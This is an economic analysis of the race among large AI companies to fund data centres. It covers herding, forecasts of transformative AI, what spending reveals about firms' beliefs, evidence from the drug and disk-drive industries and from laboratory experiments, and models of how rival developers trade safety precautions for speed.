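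A firm can see whether a rival is investing even when it can't see the rival's results. Suppose a rival commissions a private study that is favourable 60 percent of the time if the invention is possible and 20 percent of the time if it is not, and invests only if the study is favourable. A firm that thinks there is an 8 percent chance the invention is possible should raise that estimate to 21 percent if the rival invests, and lower it to 4 percent if the rival stays out. If the firm needs at least a 10 percent chance to justify investing, it should invest only if its rival does. Moscarini and Squintani find that firms do this over a range of beliefs, and suggest that such imitation is very common in real research races.

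The inference fails if the rival had other reasons to invest. Suppose it would also invest four times out of five after an unfavourable study, perhaps to protect its existing business or because cloud customers would cover the cost. Seeing it invest should then raise the firm's credence only from 8 to 8.7 percent. Firms that mistake each other's defensive spending for confidence in the technology will all become too optimistic. This is a particular danger in AI, where companies also invest to meet ordinary demand and keep up with rivals.

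Even firms that reason correctly can stay in a race too long. In Moscarini and Squintani's model, each firm starts with some private information and then sees only whether its rival is still in the race. While the rival remains, the firm assumes that the rival's information was good enough to justify staying. When the rival quits, the firm learns that this information was worse than it had thought. It may then quit immediately and regret not having left earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse. As a result, two firms with quite different costs can abandon a project at almost the same time.

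Moscarini and Squintani mention the "fifth generation" computer programmes, in which Japan, the United States, Britain and a European consortium pursued highly parallel machines from the mid-1980s and gave up in the early 1990s. Herding could explain why they quit at about the same time, but so could the public bad news that the few machines they built did not sell.

Private information can also make firms give up too soon. A pessimistic firm may leave the race before it learns that its rival had better news. In an earlier version of their paper, Moscarini and Squintani (2007) found that this can make total research too low if society is impatient enough for the invention. So Loury's conclusion that races produce too much research need not hold when firms doubt that the invention is possible and keep their evidence private.

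A rival's exit can lower an established firm's credence that the invention is possible. It also removes a threat to the firm's old business, which raises the credence the firm needs to keep going. Suppose the exit of a determined rival lowers the firm's credence from 21 percent to 8 percent. The firm would still have carried on against that rival, because its cutoff was 4.3 percent. Without the rival, the cutoff rises to 10 percent, so the firm quits as well. Spending that depends on rivalry can therefore stop abruptly, even if the news that caused the first exit would not have stopped the other firm by itself.

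## What firms believe and what their spending reveals

How a company should respond to a rival depends on how likely it thinks transformative AI is, and companies do not publish that estimate. Outsiders can look at what forecasters and company leaders say about transformative AI, or try to infer the estimate from what companies spend. The inference is difficult because a budget also reflects the size of the prize, the strength of the competition and the habits of managers.

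### What forecasters say

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events). The survey asked about a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

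The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert put the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25 percent, and by 2050 at 50 percent. Multiplying these answers gives overall chances of roughly 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. Superforecasters also said 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

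If the yearly chance stays constant, a 20 percent chance over 13 years is about 1.7 percent a year, or about 10 percent over the six years that Alphabet expects a server to last. In the two-firm example, an established firm needed a credence of at least 6.7 percent to justify investing if its rival invested, and at least 10 percent if it didn't. A company that agreed with the median expert would roughly meet the higher threshold over a server's life and be well above it over 13 years.

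The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports forecasts for a nearer date, 2030. The sample was 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, the economists gave a 14 percent chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030. They expected AI to improve a great deal by then, but growth and productivity to stay close to their historical trends. A company director who shared that view could believe in the technology without expecting it to enlarge the economy much. A winner's gains would then come largely from other companies.

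Small changes in a question can produce very different answers. Wachter and Wachter cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the survey asked instead when every occupation could be fully automated, the date moved to 2116. In March 2026, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus was about 2028, down from about 2060 four years earlier.

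Readers can also mistake a survey answer for the probability a respondent assigns to an outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) drew criticism over a figure of 23 percent, which the institute had presented as the average expert's probability of rapid progress by 2030. The survey had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at that date. A panellist could be certain that 23 percent of colleagues would choose it, so the answer did not reveal the panellist's own probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected its wording.

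### Which spenders are doubtful?

The most confident forecasts come from people who run AI laboratories. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted in April 2025 that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence within five years. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026, and later moved the date to roughly 2028, according to Wachter and Wachter. They also quote Elon Musk, who controls the AI developer xAI, as saying in May 2026 that digital intelligence would exceed the sum of human intelligence within five years.

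Among the leaders of the four largest spenders, Zuckerberg has been unsure when very capable AI will come, but not whether it will. Pichai defended Alphabet's spending without forecasting such AI. However, Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, so at least one senior person at the company is confident that it will come.

Even if Amazon doubts transformative AI, it may build as much computing capacity as a firm that believes in it, because its customers are confident. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on its commitments to supply OpenAI with 2 gigawatts of capacity and Anthropic with 5. Amazon has to believe that these customers will pay their bills, which is a much weaker belief than that their forecasts are right.

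AI company leaders have recently forecast progress better than most independent forecasters, although there is good reason to discount forecasts they use to raise money. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

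Some forecasts were far too conservative. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve a mathematical problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward. OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had forecast a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions, but models had reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

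Most forecasters were right, though, that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Transformative AI would affect these the most, so the errors about mathematics and revenue don't translate directly into a higher *p*.

Recent tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also had mixed results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of tasks models could complete in METR's original tests, measured by how long the tasks take people, doubled every four months. In the updated tests, which include much longer tasks, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success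 depends on judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Much valuable work needs that kind of judgement, so a director could still reasonably doubt that transformative AI is close. But it has become harder to believe that the chance of it arriving in the next decade is only 1 or 2 percent, and probably fewer firms think the odds are low now than in 2024. The chief executives of the leading laboratories never thought the odds were low, if they meant what they said.

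### What break-even spending implies

Wachter and Wachter try to infer firms' expectations from their investment. They assume that firms keep building until the last dollar spent only just pays for itself. In their model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to AI's productivity, so firms that choose to own twice as much must think that productivity has doubled.

The calculation covers the four companies and Oracle, which together had capital spending of $155 billion in 2022. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and the firms were only replacing it, they owned about $620 billion worth. Actual and expected spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion. That has to replace the equipment that wears out in the first year, enlarge the stock to *J* times its old size and then maintain it for three more years:

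620 × (0.25 + *J* − 1 + 0.75*J*) = 2,452, which gives *J* ≈ 2.7.

*J* is the jump in productivity that managers would have to believe has already happened for the spending to break even, not how likely they think transformative AI is. Its value is sensitive to the inputs. Estimated spending for 2027 makes up 44 percent of the total, though no firm had issued formal guidance for that year. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, *J* would be about 2.4. If equipment lasted six years instead of four, it would be 2.3.

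To project growth, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Cumulative GDP growth from AI | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

They chose 50 percent because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, so these probabilities are assumptions rather than evidence of what firms believe. For the years after 2030, they use share prices to infer a 4 percent yearly chance of a jump. This inference attributes to AI all of the 7 percent annual dividend growth that they estimate investors in American stocks expect.

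Even the figure of 2.7 assumes that the first jump in productivity has already happened. In the same model, a company also builds ahead of a jump it thinks is only possible. By Wachter and Wachter's formula, a firm would want 2.7 times its old equipment if it were sure productivity had risen 2.7 times, or if it saw a 10 percent chance of a 33-fold rise in the coming year. A firm confident of a moderate improvement could therefore have the same budget as one betting on a much larger but unlikely one.

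The budgets look small beside the boldest forecasts. Wachter and Wachter interpret Amodei's "country of geniuses" as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. Reaching that output would take about three further jumps, one more than in their most extreme scenario. Either the large spenders expect much less than Amodei does, or they can't build fast enough to act on such expectations.

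The break-even assumption is also weak because a firm's return can exceed the industry's gain. Suppose a company's last $10 billion data centre earns back exactly $10 billion, but $4 billion of that comes from customers who would otherwise have used a rival's. The industry has then spent $10 billion to gain $6 billion. Anyone who infers AI's productivity from the company's decision to build it will overestimate that productivity.

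Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that a race can have this effect. They also calculate the jump for each firm separately, as if that firm expected to be the only survivor, and get figures from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This does not remove the effect of the race, because each firm's return still includes business taken from rivals. Oracle's figure is probably high more because it spent only $5 billion in 2022 than because it is unusually optimistic. If the BIS estimate is right and firms invest 1.5 times as much as they should, removing the excess from the five firms' total lowers the implied jump from 2.7 to about 1.9.

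Spending can also understate the rise in productivity. Wachter and Wachter point out that cautious managers may invest too little, as may firms that want to keep capacity scarce and prices high.

### Expensive shares as insurance

Share prices are just as hard to interpret. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) argues that investors pay a high price for AI shares partly because the shares insure them against harm from AI. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline.

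In the model, each year brings a small chance of a sudden leap in AI. After a leap, total consumption rises by half, but the typical investor's share of it halves, so that investor consumes 25 percent less. The dividends of AI companies more than triple, while those of other companies rise by a fifth. AI shares therefore pay most when the investor most needs the money. With the risk aversion that Chen assumes, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to the investor after the leap as before it.

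| Yearly chance of a leap | Price of AI shares (multiple of dividends) | Price of other shares (multiple of dividends) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |

A 1 percent annual chance of a leap to transformative AI, which amounts to 26 percent over 30 years, is enough to double the price of AI shares relative to others. If one in five such leaps caused human extinction, the price ratio would fall to 1.7, because the shares would pay nothing in those cases.

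The premium depends on investors being unable to buy the assets that would protect them better, such as founders' stakes and shares in companies that don't exist yet. Chen's only evidence is that the technology-heavy NASDAQ has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, and Chen concedes that part of the difference reflects higher earnings. The model shows only that insurance could explain high prices.

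If it does, it affects the companies' budgets. A company with expensive shares can sell some to pay for data centres, as Alphabet did in June. It might then build for transformative AI even if it had no rival to fear and neither its managers nor its shareholders thought the technology likely.

### One budget, many credences

In the contest model, four equal firms that each spend $187.5 billion could have a credence of 5 percent or 50 percent, depending on the stake. To infer the credence from the spending, an outsider would have to know the stake, how strongly spending affects the chance of winning (the exponent *r*), and how much of the money customers will repay.

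| *r* | Share of spending that customers repay | Implied *pV* ($bn) | Credence if the stake is $20 trillion | Credence if the stake is $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1,000 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | None | 2,000 | 10% | 100% |
| 4/3 | None | 750 | 3.75% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 80% | 200 | 1% | 10% |

A company could spend the same $187.5 billion whether it barely believes in transformative AI or is certain of it. Its total spending is therefore no evidence of whether it is a doubter caught in a race.

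Changes in spending could reveal more, because the same news should change a doubter's spending by a larger percentage than a believer's. Suppose new evidence triples the odds of transformative AI. A firm that had put the probability at 5 percent would raise it to about 14 percent, while one that had put it at 50 percent would raise it to 75 percent. If the stake stays the same, four firms that started at 5 percent should then raise their spending by about 170 percent, and four that started at 50 percent should raise theirs by 50 percent.

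The four companies' guidance for 2026 rose by about 14 percent between January and October, while AI made remarkable progress. That rise is far below either figure, but it doesn't rule out either belief. Chips and power were scarce, and no company could have doubled its construction in nine months. Ordinary customers also pay for much of the capacity, and their demand need not depend on how likely anyone thinks transformative AI is.

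### Explanations that need no strategy

The spending may come from managers copying one another rather than from careful calculation. In 1990 the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed how managers who care about their reputations can follow one another into bad investments. Suppose half of all managers are able and read the evidence in the same way, while the other half choose as if by tossing a coin. If two managers make the same choice, an observer who thinks they decided independently should raise the estimated chance that each is able from 50 to 60 percent. If they choose differently, the estimate should fall to 33 percent.

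A manager who privately doubts transformative AI may still build because other firms are building. If the investment fails, the manager's reputation suffers less because the others made the same mistake. This can happen even if a rival's success poses no threat and the company would be safer staying out.

Founder control lets one person act on a belief that other shareholders don't hold. It could matter at Meta, where Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes. It can't be the main explanation for the whole industry, because no founder controls Amazon or Microsoft. Microsoft has raised its spending since 2022 by a larger multiple than Meta has, judging by 2026 guidance.

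Managers may also be overconfident about their own company even if they doubt the technology. In the two-firm example, a firm that thinks it has a 75 percent chance of beating an investing rival, rather than an even chance, needs a credence of only 4.4 percent (100/(0.75 × 3,000)) to justify investing. When both firms think this, at least one is wrong, and both may invest at odds too low to justify it.

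Shareholder pressure is currently the least convincing of these explanations. Technology shares fell on 30 October partly because of the spending, which suggests many investors wanted less of it. Shareholders may have pushed harder for investment earlier in the boom, when the companies could still pay for it out of cash flow.

### What happens when a rival cuts

The best test of why companies spend on AI would be a large spending cut by one of them for a reason unrelated to AI's prospects, such as the failure of its main lender. The other companies would learn nothing new about the technology, so their reactions would show why they had been spending.

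| Why a company spends | Likely response to the rival's cut |
|---|---|
| Ordinary demand | Builds more, to serve the rival's customers |
| Contest with a much bigger spender | Builds more, because each dollar now improves its odds by more |
| Contest with an equal | Cuts slightly |
| Defence of its old business against that rival alone | May stop, if the rival has quit for good |
| Managers' reputations | Cuts, because continuing would now stand out |
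| Overconfidence | Changes little |

In the Tullock contest, the firm with a 2 percent chance of a $20 trillion stake spent $33 billion against a confident rival's $331 billion. If that rival cut its spending to $200 billion, the doubtful firm should raise its own to $83 billion. If its rival were instead an equal one that cut from $100 billion to $50 billion, the firm should cut its own spending only from $100 billion to $91 billion.

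If a company stopped spending altogether after a rival cut back, it might no longer need to defend its business, or its managers might no longer be able to justify the spending by pointing to their rivals. Knowing which rival had cut would help separate these explanations. A company protecting its search business should react most to a rival that threatens search, while managers worried about their reputations should react most to the companies investors compare them with.

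Internal documents would be even better evidence. A board paper that forecast revenue with and without transformative AI would show how much of the investment the company expected to recover from ordinary customers. If it also gave the probability of each case, outsiders would no longer have to guess from the company's budget how likely it thinks transformative AI is.

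## Whether firms really race: evidence from drugs, disk drives and laboratory games

In *Racing To Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) used confidential internal figures from ten large drug companies to test whether each spent more on research when its rivals did. They found very little evidence of racing, even though textbooks often introduce the patent race as two drug companies chasing the same molecule. Studies of disk drives have found stronger signs of racing, and people in laboratory contests for money spend far more than theory predicts.

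### Ten drug companies

The ten companies, five American and five European, did about a quarter of the world's drug research. Their figures covered more than 17 years and showed spending on each research programme, such as the search for ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs. ACE inhibitors look like the product of a race, because about a dozen similar drugs eventually reached the market after the American company Squibb patented captopril in 1977.

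Cockburn (1999), in *Racing to Invest – Patent Races in Pharmaceutical Research?*, compares the theory to the Klondike gold rush, where news of gold brings many prospectors to the same place and each nugget one finds leaves less for the others. If drug companies behaved this way, their spending on the same class of drug would rise together, and each would get less from its research as its rivals succeeded. But a scientific discovery could also lead companies to invest at the same time, even if they ignored one another. To account for this, Cockburn and Henderson tracked the 100 most cited papers in the life sciences each year and treated their publication as news that might prompt all the companies to invest.

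Neither prediction held up. Companies' spending on the same class of drugs was only weakly correlated, and the correlation disappeared once Cockburn and Henderson accounted for scientific opportunities. Changes in spending were not correlated. The best predictor of a company's spending was its spending the year before, since drug companies seldom start or close programmes. A company whose rivals were 10 percent more productive than average, measured by important patents per research dollar, was itself about 2 percent more productive. Cockburn and Henderson think this is because companies learn from one another's results.

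Cockburn and Henderson warn that their findings do not rule out strategic behaviour. When the leader speeds up, a company far behind may give up while one nearly level may spend more, and the two reactions could cancel out in the average. The study also covers only drug discovery, and companies may compete differently in clinical trials.

Having a rival can also make a firm spend more even if the firm does not match increases in that rival's budget. The doubtful firm in the lottery contest spent $100 billion only because it had an equal rival. But if that rival raised its spending to $120 billion, the firm should cut its own budget by less than $1 billion. The drug study is therefore good evidence that companies do not match each other dollar for dollar, but weaker evidence against the claim that competition makes them spend more.

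### When a rival's drug fails

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, studied a more visible event, a rival's decision to abandon a drug. The data cover 10,639 projects, each testing one drug against one disease, that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. These trials are usually the first major test of whether a drug works. When a rival's drug fails, the remaining companies have one fewer competitor, but the failure is also a sign that drugs that work the same way may fail too. Krieger grouped rivals by disease and biological mechanism to separate the two effects.

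| What the failed drug had in common with the company's own | Rate at which the company abandoned its project in the next two quarters |
|---|---|
| Disease and mechanism | More than doubled |
| Mechanism only | Rose by 18 percent |
| Disease only | No significant change |

Companies normally abandoned about 1.2 percent of projects each quarter, so the rate after the closest kind of failure was roughly 2.5 percent. Krieger saw no rise in abandonment in the three quarters before a rival's announcement, which makes it less likely that similar projects ended together because each company had found the same problem for itself.

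The last row comes closest to testing rivalry alone, because the failure of a drug that works differently gives a company little reason to doubt its own. On average, companies were no more or less likely to continue after such a failure. They became more likely to continue only where there was little competition, presumably because they could then expect a much larger share of the market.

Krieger also found signs that companies are more willing to test risky drugs when several rivals are testing similar ones. The rivals' results help them decide early whether to stop, so they risk less money. Rivals' research can therefore encourage a firm to do more of its own, even if it isn't afraid of losing to them.

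These results show whether companies continued their projects, but not how much they spent on them. Still, the AI companies resemble those in the first row of the table, since they compete for many of the same customers and train similar models. If one of them gave up because its models had stopped improving, the drug evidence suggests that the others would become much more likely to give up too. If it stopped because its lender had failed, the others would probably carry on much as before.

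### Learning from rivals and losing customers to them

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, looked for the same two effects among American firms in many industries. A firm can learn from companies that work on similar technology and lose customers to companies that sell similar products, and these are often different companies. To identify cause and effect, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives that made research cheaper for some firms than for others. The gains from learning outweighed the losses from competition, so society's gross return on research was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it.

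They also estimated how firms respond to rivals. When the accumulated research of companies selling similar products was 10 percent larger, a firm's ratio of research spending to sales was about 0.8 percent higher. The figure is about 0.5 percent in a larger sample that runs to 2015. Even this small response may be overstated, because the ratio also rises when a firm loses sales to a rival and its research spending stays the same.

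Rivals' research hurt drug companies more than it hurt makers of computer hardware or medical devices. The weak reactions in Cockburn and Henderson's study therefore can't be due to drug companies having little to fear from one another.

### Disk drives and computer chips

The clearest field evidence of racing comes from hard disk drives, which went through several generations in about two decades. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms trailing the technological leader innovated more, as Reinganum's model of challengers and incumbents would suggest. This held after controls for technological opportunity, shortage of finance and the turnover of firms. The pattern was weaker where many firms had entered the market or where manufacturers made drives for their own computers. Firms in those positions have less reason to react to any one competitor,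 which supports the view that rivalry contributed to the pattern. But followers may also innovate more because catching up is easier than making new advances, and the comparison can't show how much the leader would have innovated without them.

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) examines how rivalry affected established firms. When desktop computers switched from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, the makers of the old drives were slower than newcomers to sell the new ones. Igami built a model of the industry from 1981 to 1998 in which firms decide each year whether to launch the new drive. He fitted it to their actual decisions, then reran it with one motive or advantage removed at a time. The results below come from an earlier version of the paper, Igami (2013). The gap is the percentage of newcomers that had launched the new drive minus the percentage of established firms that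 had, averaged over the first half of the period.

| Simulation | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 10.3 |
| Established firms ignore the sales their old drives would lose | 5.3 |
| Firms ignore how their launches affect rivals | 16.5 |
| Launching costs established firms and newcomers the same | 51.7 |

Reluctance to undercut their own old products explains about half of the established firms' delay, or at least 57 percent in the 2017 version. The wish to enter before rivals had about as strong an effect in the opposite direction. Without it, the gap would have been 59 percent wider. In the fitted model, the share of established firms launching the new drives in a given year rose to 37 percent shortly before 1988, just ahead of a surge in demand. It then fell to 1 percent because about a dozen firms were already selling the drives, and one more would have earned too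 little to cover its costs.

This is good evidence that fear of rivals can hurry an established firm, but it comes from simulations and is only as reliable as the model behind them. The third simulation removes all strategic thinking about the future, not just the motive to pre-empt rivals. The firms were also not in doubt about the technology, because the industry broadly agreed on what the next generation of drives would look like. Each firm had only to decide when to make them.

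Igami also simulated a patent that allowed only firms that launched in the first year to make the new drives. Spending on launches through 1998 fell by 65 percent, while consumers lost only 14 percent of their benefit. The patent left society slightly better off over those years but worse off once later years were included. Competition thus accounted for most of the launch spending in the model, and some of the spending that looked like duplication eventually benefited society.

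Competition does not always speed up innovation. In *Does AMD spur Intel to innovate more?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) estimated a model of the PC processor market and found that quality would have improved 4.2 percent faster if Intel had not faced AMD, although higher prices would have left consumers $12 billion a year worse off. Processors last for years, so a monopolist has to improve them to persuade its customers to buy again. This argument applies less to AI companies, which mostly charge for their models by the month or by the amount of use and so do not compete with their own past sales.

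### Contests in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers set the prize and the odds, so they can compare what people spend with the exact equilibrium. *A Survey of Experimental Research on Contests, All-Pay Auctions and Tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2015) reports that participants in lottery contests usually spend more than the equilibrium amount. An earlier review, *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013), puts the median excess across 30 experiments at 72 percent. In the contest between four equal firms, that excess would raise combined spending from $750 billion to $1,290 billion, which is more than the stake's expected value of $1,000 billion.

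One explanation for the overspending is that people enjoy winning. In *Experimental Comparison of Multi-Stage and One-Stage Contests*, Sheremeta (2010) offered participants a prize worth nothing, and about 40 percent still paid to compete for it. People may also want to earn more than their opponents, overestimate small chances of winning, or make mistakes. Practice reduces the overspending but does not eliminate it.

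Companies make large decisions in groups, which may reduce overspending. Sheremeta and Zhang (2010), in *Can Groups Solve the Problem of Over-Bidding in Contests?*, found that groups spent 25 percent less than individuals. A reduction of that size would cut an excess of 72 percent to 29 percent.

Other experiments let participants see who is ahead and adjust their spending as the race goes on. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's multi-stage race, in which the leader should in theory work harder than the follower, and found only partial support for the theory. In *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010), participants competed for a series of prizes with no fixed end, which is closer to the AI market. They invested most when they were close together, and in most versions of the race one player tended to gain a lasting lead.

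Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, increased competition by reducing what two firms could earn while their technology was equally good. Firms that were level then invested more, since pulling ahead had become more valuable, but those that had fallen behind invested less. A study that averaged the two groups could find no effect, which may partly explain the drug company results.

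Participants in such experiments usually play for small sums, often with money the researcher has given them, and they know that the prize exists. Overspending could be smaller among firms that doubt there is a prize, or larger among managers who are spending shareholders' money and would enjoy the victory themselves.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

No published study appears to have measured how an AI company's spending responds to a rival's announcement. The BIS estimate of overinvestment doesn't measure this either, because it comes from a model that assumes firms compete in this way. The response would be hard to measure because the four largest spenders each reported only 15 quarters of results from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026, and most of those 60 observations belong to the same steep rise. The companies also report at about the same time, buy many of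 the same chips and hear the same technical news, so the simultaneous growth of their budgets doesn't prove that they are matching one another. Cockburn and Henderson faced the same problem with drug companies, which were responding to the same scientific opportunities.

Three differences give good reason to expect stronger reactions to rivals' spending in AI than in drugs. Drug companies kept their programme budgets confidential, so rivals couldn't match them. Each company also had many competitors, so any one rival's plans mattered less. By contrast, AI spending is concentrated in a few companies that publish their capital spending every quarter. Drug budgets also hardly changed from year to year, whereas AI companies have shown they can expand theirs very quickly.

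Drug races can also have more than one winner. A patent protects a particular molecule, so a company that loses the race to patent one can often sell another for the same disease. Today's AI market has room for several leaders too, so the drug evidence is more relevant to competition for current customers than to a race for transformative AI that only one firm can win.

*Is AI like disk drives?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether AI firms face payoffs like those of disk drive makers, among whom the company with the densest drive could take many of its competitors' customers. Sales on OpenRouter suggest they do, because when leading models lost revenue share, most of it went to newer models from other companies. If AI follows the same pattern, firms behind the leader should push hardest, while a company like Alphabet should hurry to keep up but hesitate to damage its search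 business.

Even so, rivalry alone could explain the growth in AI spending only if it were far stronger than in the industries economists have measured. The four companies' combined spending in 2026 is on course to be about four and a half times its 2022 level. If each reacted to its rivals as the firms studied by Bloom and colleagues did, an increase of that size by the others would raise its own spending by only about 13 percent. For rivalry alone to sustain the rise, each company would have to match its rivals' percentage increases almost in full, a reaction about 12 times as strong. The comparison is crude because it applies an estimate for research to spending on data centres. The firms in these studies also mostly stood to lose sales of particular products to a rival, and few had reason to fear losing their whole business.

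## How firms divide resources between speed and safety

Rivalry can affect safety even if it hardly changes total spending, because a firm can respond to a competitor by moving people and computing power from safety work to development. How readily it does so depends on the kind of safety work. Catastrophic-risk safety work guards against a disaster from very capable AI, while everyday safety work guards against the unreliable and harmful products that customers and courts already penalise. Most formal models of AI races are about catastrophic risk.

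### Cutting corners to win

Several of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ* with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

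A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company can have a high *e* without any ill will. In the two-firm model of investment, the losing firm was worth nothing. If a disaster would also leave it worth nothing, shareholders who care only about the share price have an enmity of 1. Most people in the company would presumably mind a disaster more than a bankruptcy, which lowers *e*.

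Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it has now added *ε* to the chance of disaster, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

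*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or the team chooses complete safety if this is more than 1. Extra teams make everyone less careful because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With five teams that happens a fifth of the time, while the advantage gained by cutting a corner is as large as ever.

If each team knows only its own capability, its safety level is *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams can take more care and still win.

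If all capabilities are public, the leader's choice of safety level depends on the capability gap Δ between the best team and the next. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. The second team therefore doesn't try to overtake as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, and the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, while one that is only 0.1 ahead chooses 0.2.

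The table shows the probability of disaster when *μ* is 2, which means the largest possible difference in capability between teams is twice what a team can gain by abandoning all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

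Lower enmity always makes the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to firms that share the prize, which can make them more careful because they then lose less if a rival wins.

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. With *μ* at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

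The most surprising result is that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Whether the risk is higher when teams know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the case. For example, with two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* at 1, the risk is 56 percent if teams know only their own capabilities and 42 percent if all capabilities are public.

In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) trace the danger of public information to the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. They find that when luck also affects who wins, public information is often safer than private information, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, though those who learn that they are close still cut corners. This matters for AI companies because they can learn a lot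 about each other from the models they release, and luck surely has some influence on who makes the next advance.

Their draft also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter. Followers tend to be less careful than leaders, and each firm is tempted to rely on the other's precautions.

### How the number of firms matters

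Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds instead that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more makes everyone more careful. In Polborn's model, the least restrained player determines the risk of catastrophe, whether or not that player wins. A firm can't avoid the consequences of its own recklessness by losing, so extra rivals don't make it care less about those consequences. But extra rivals do make a small advantage less likely to decide the contest, so a firm has less to gain from being reckless.

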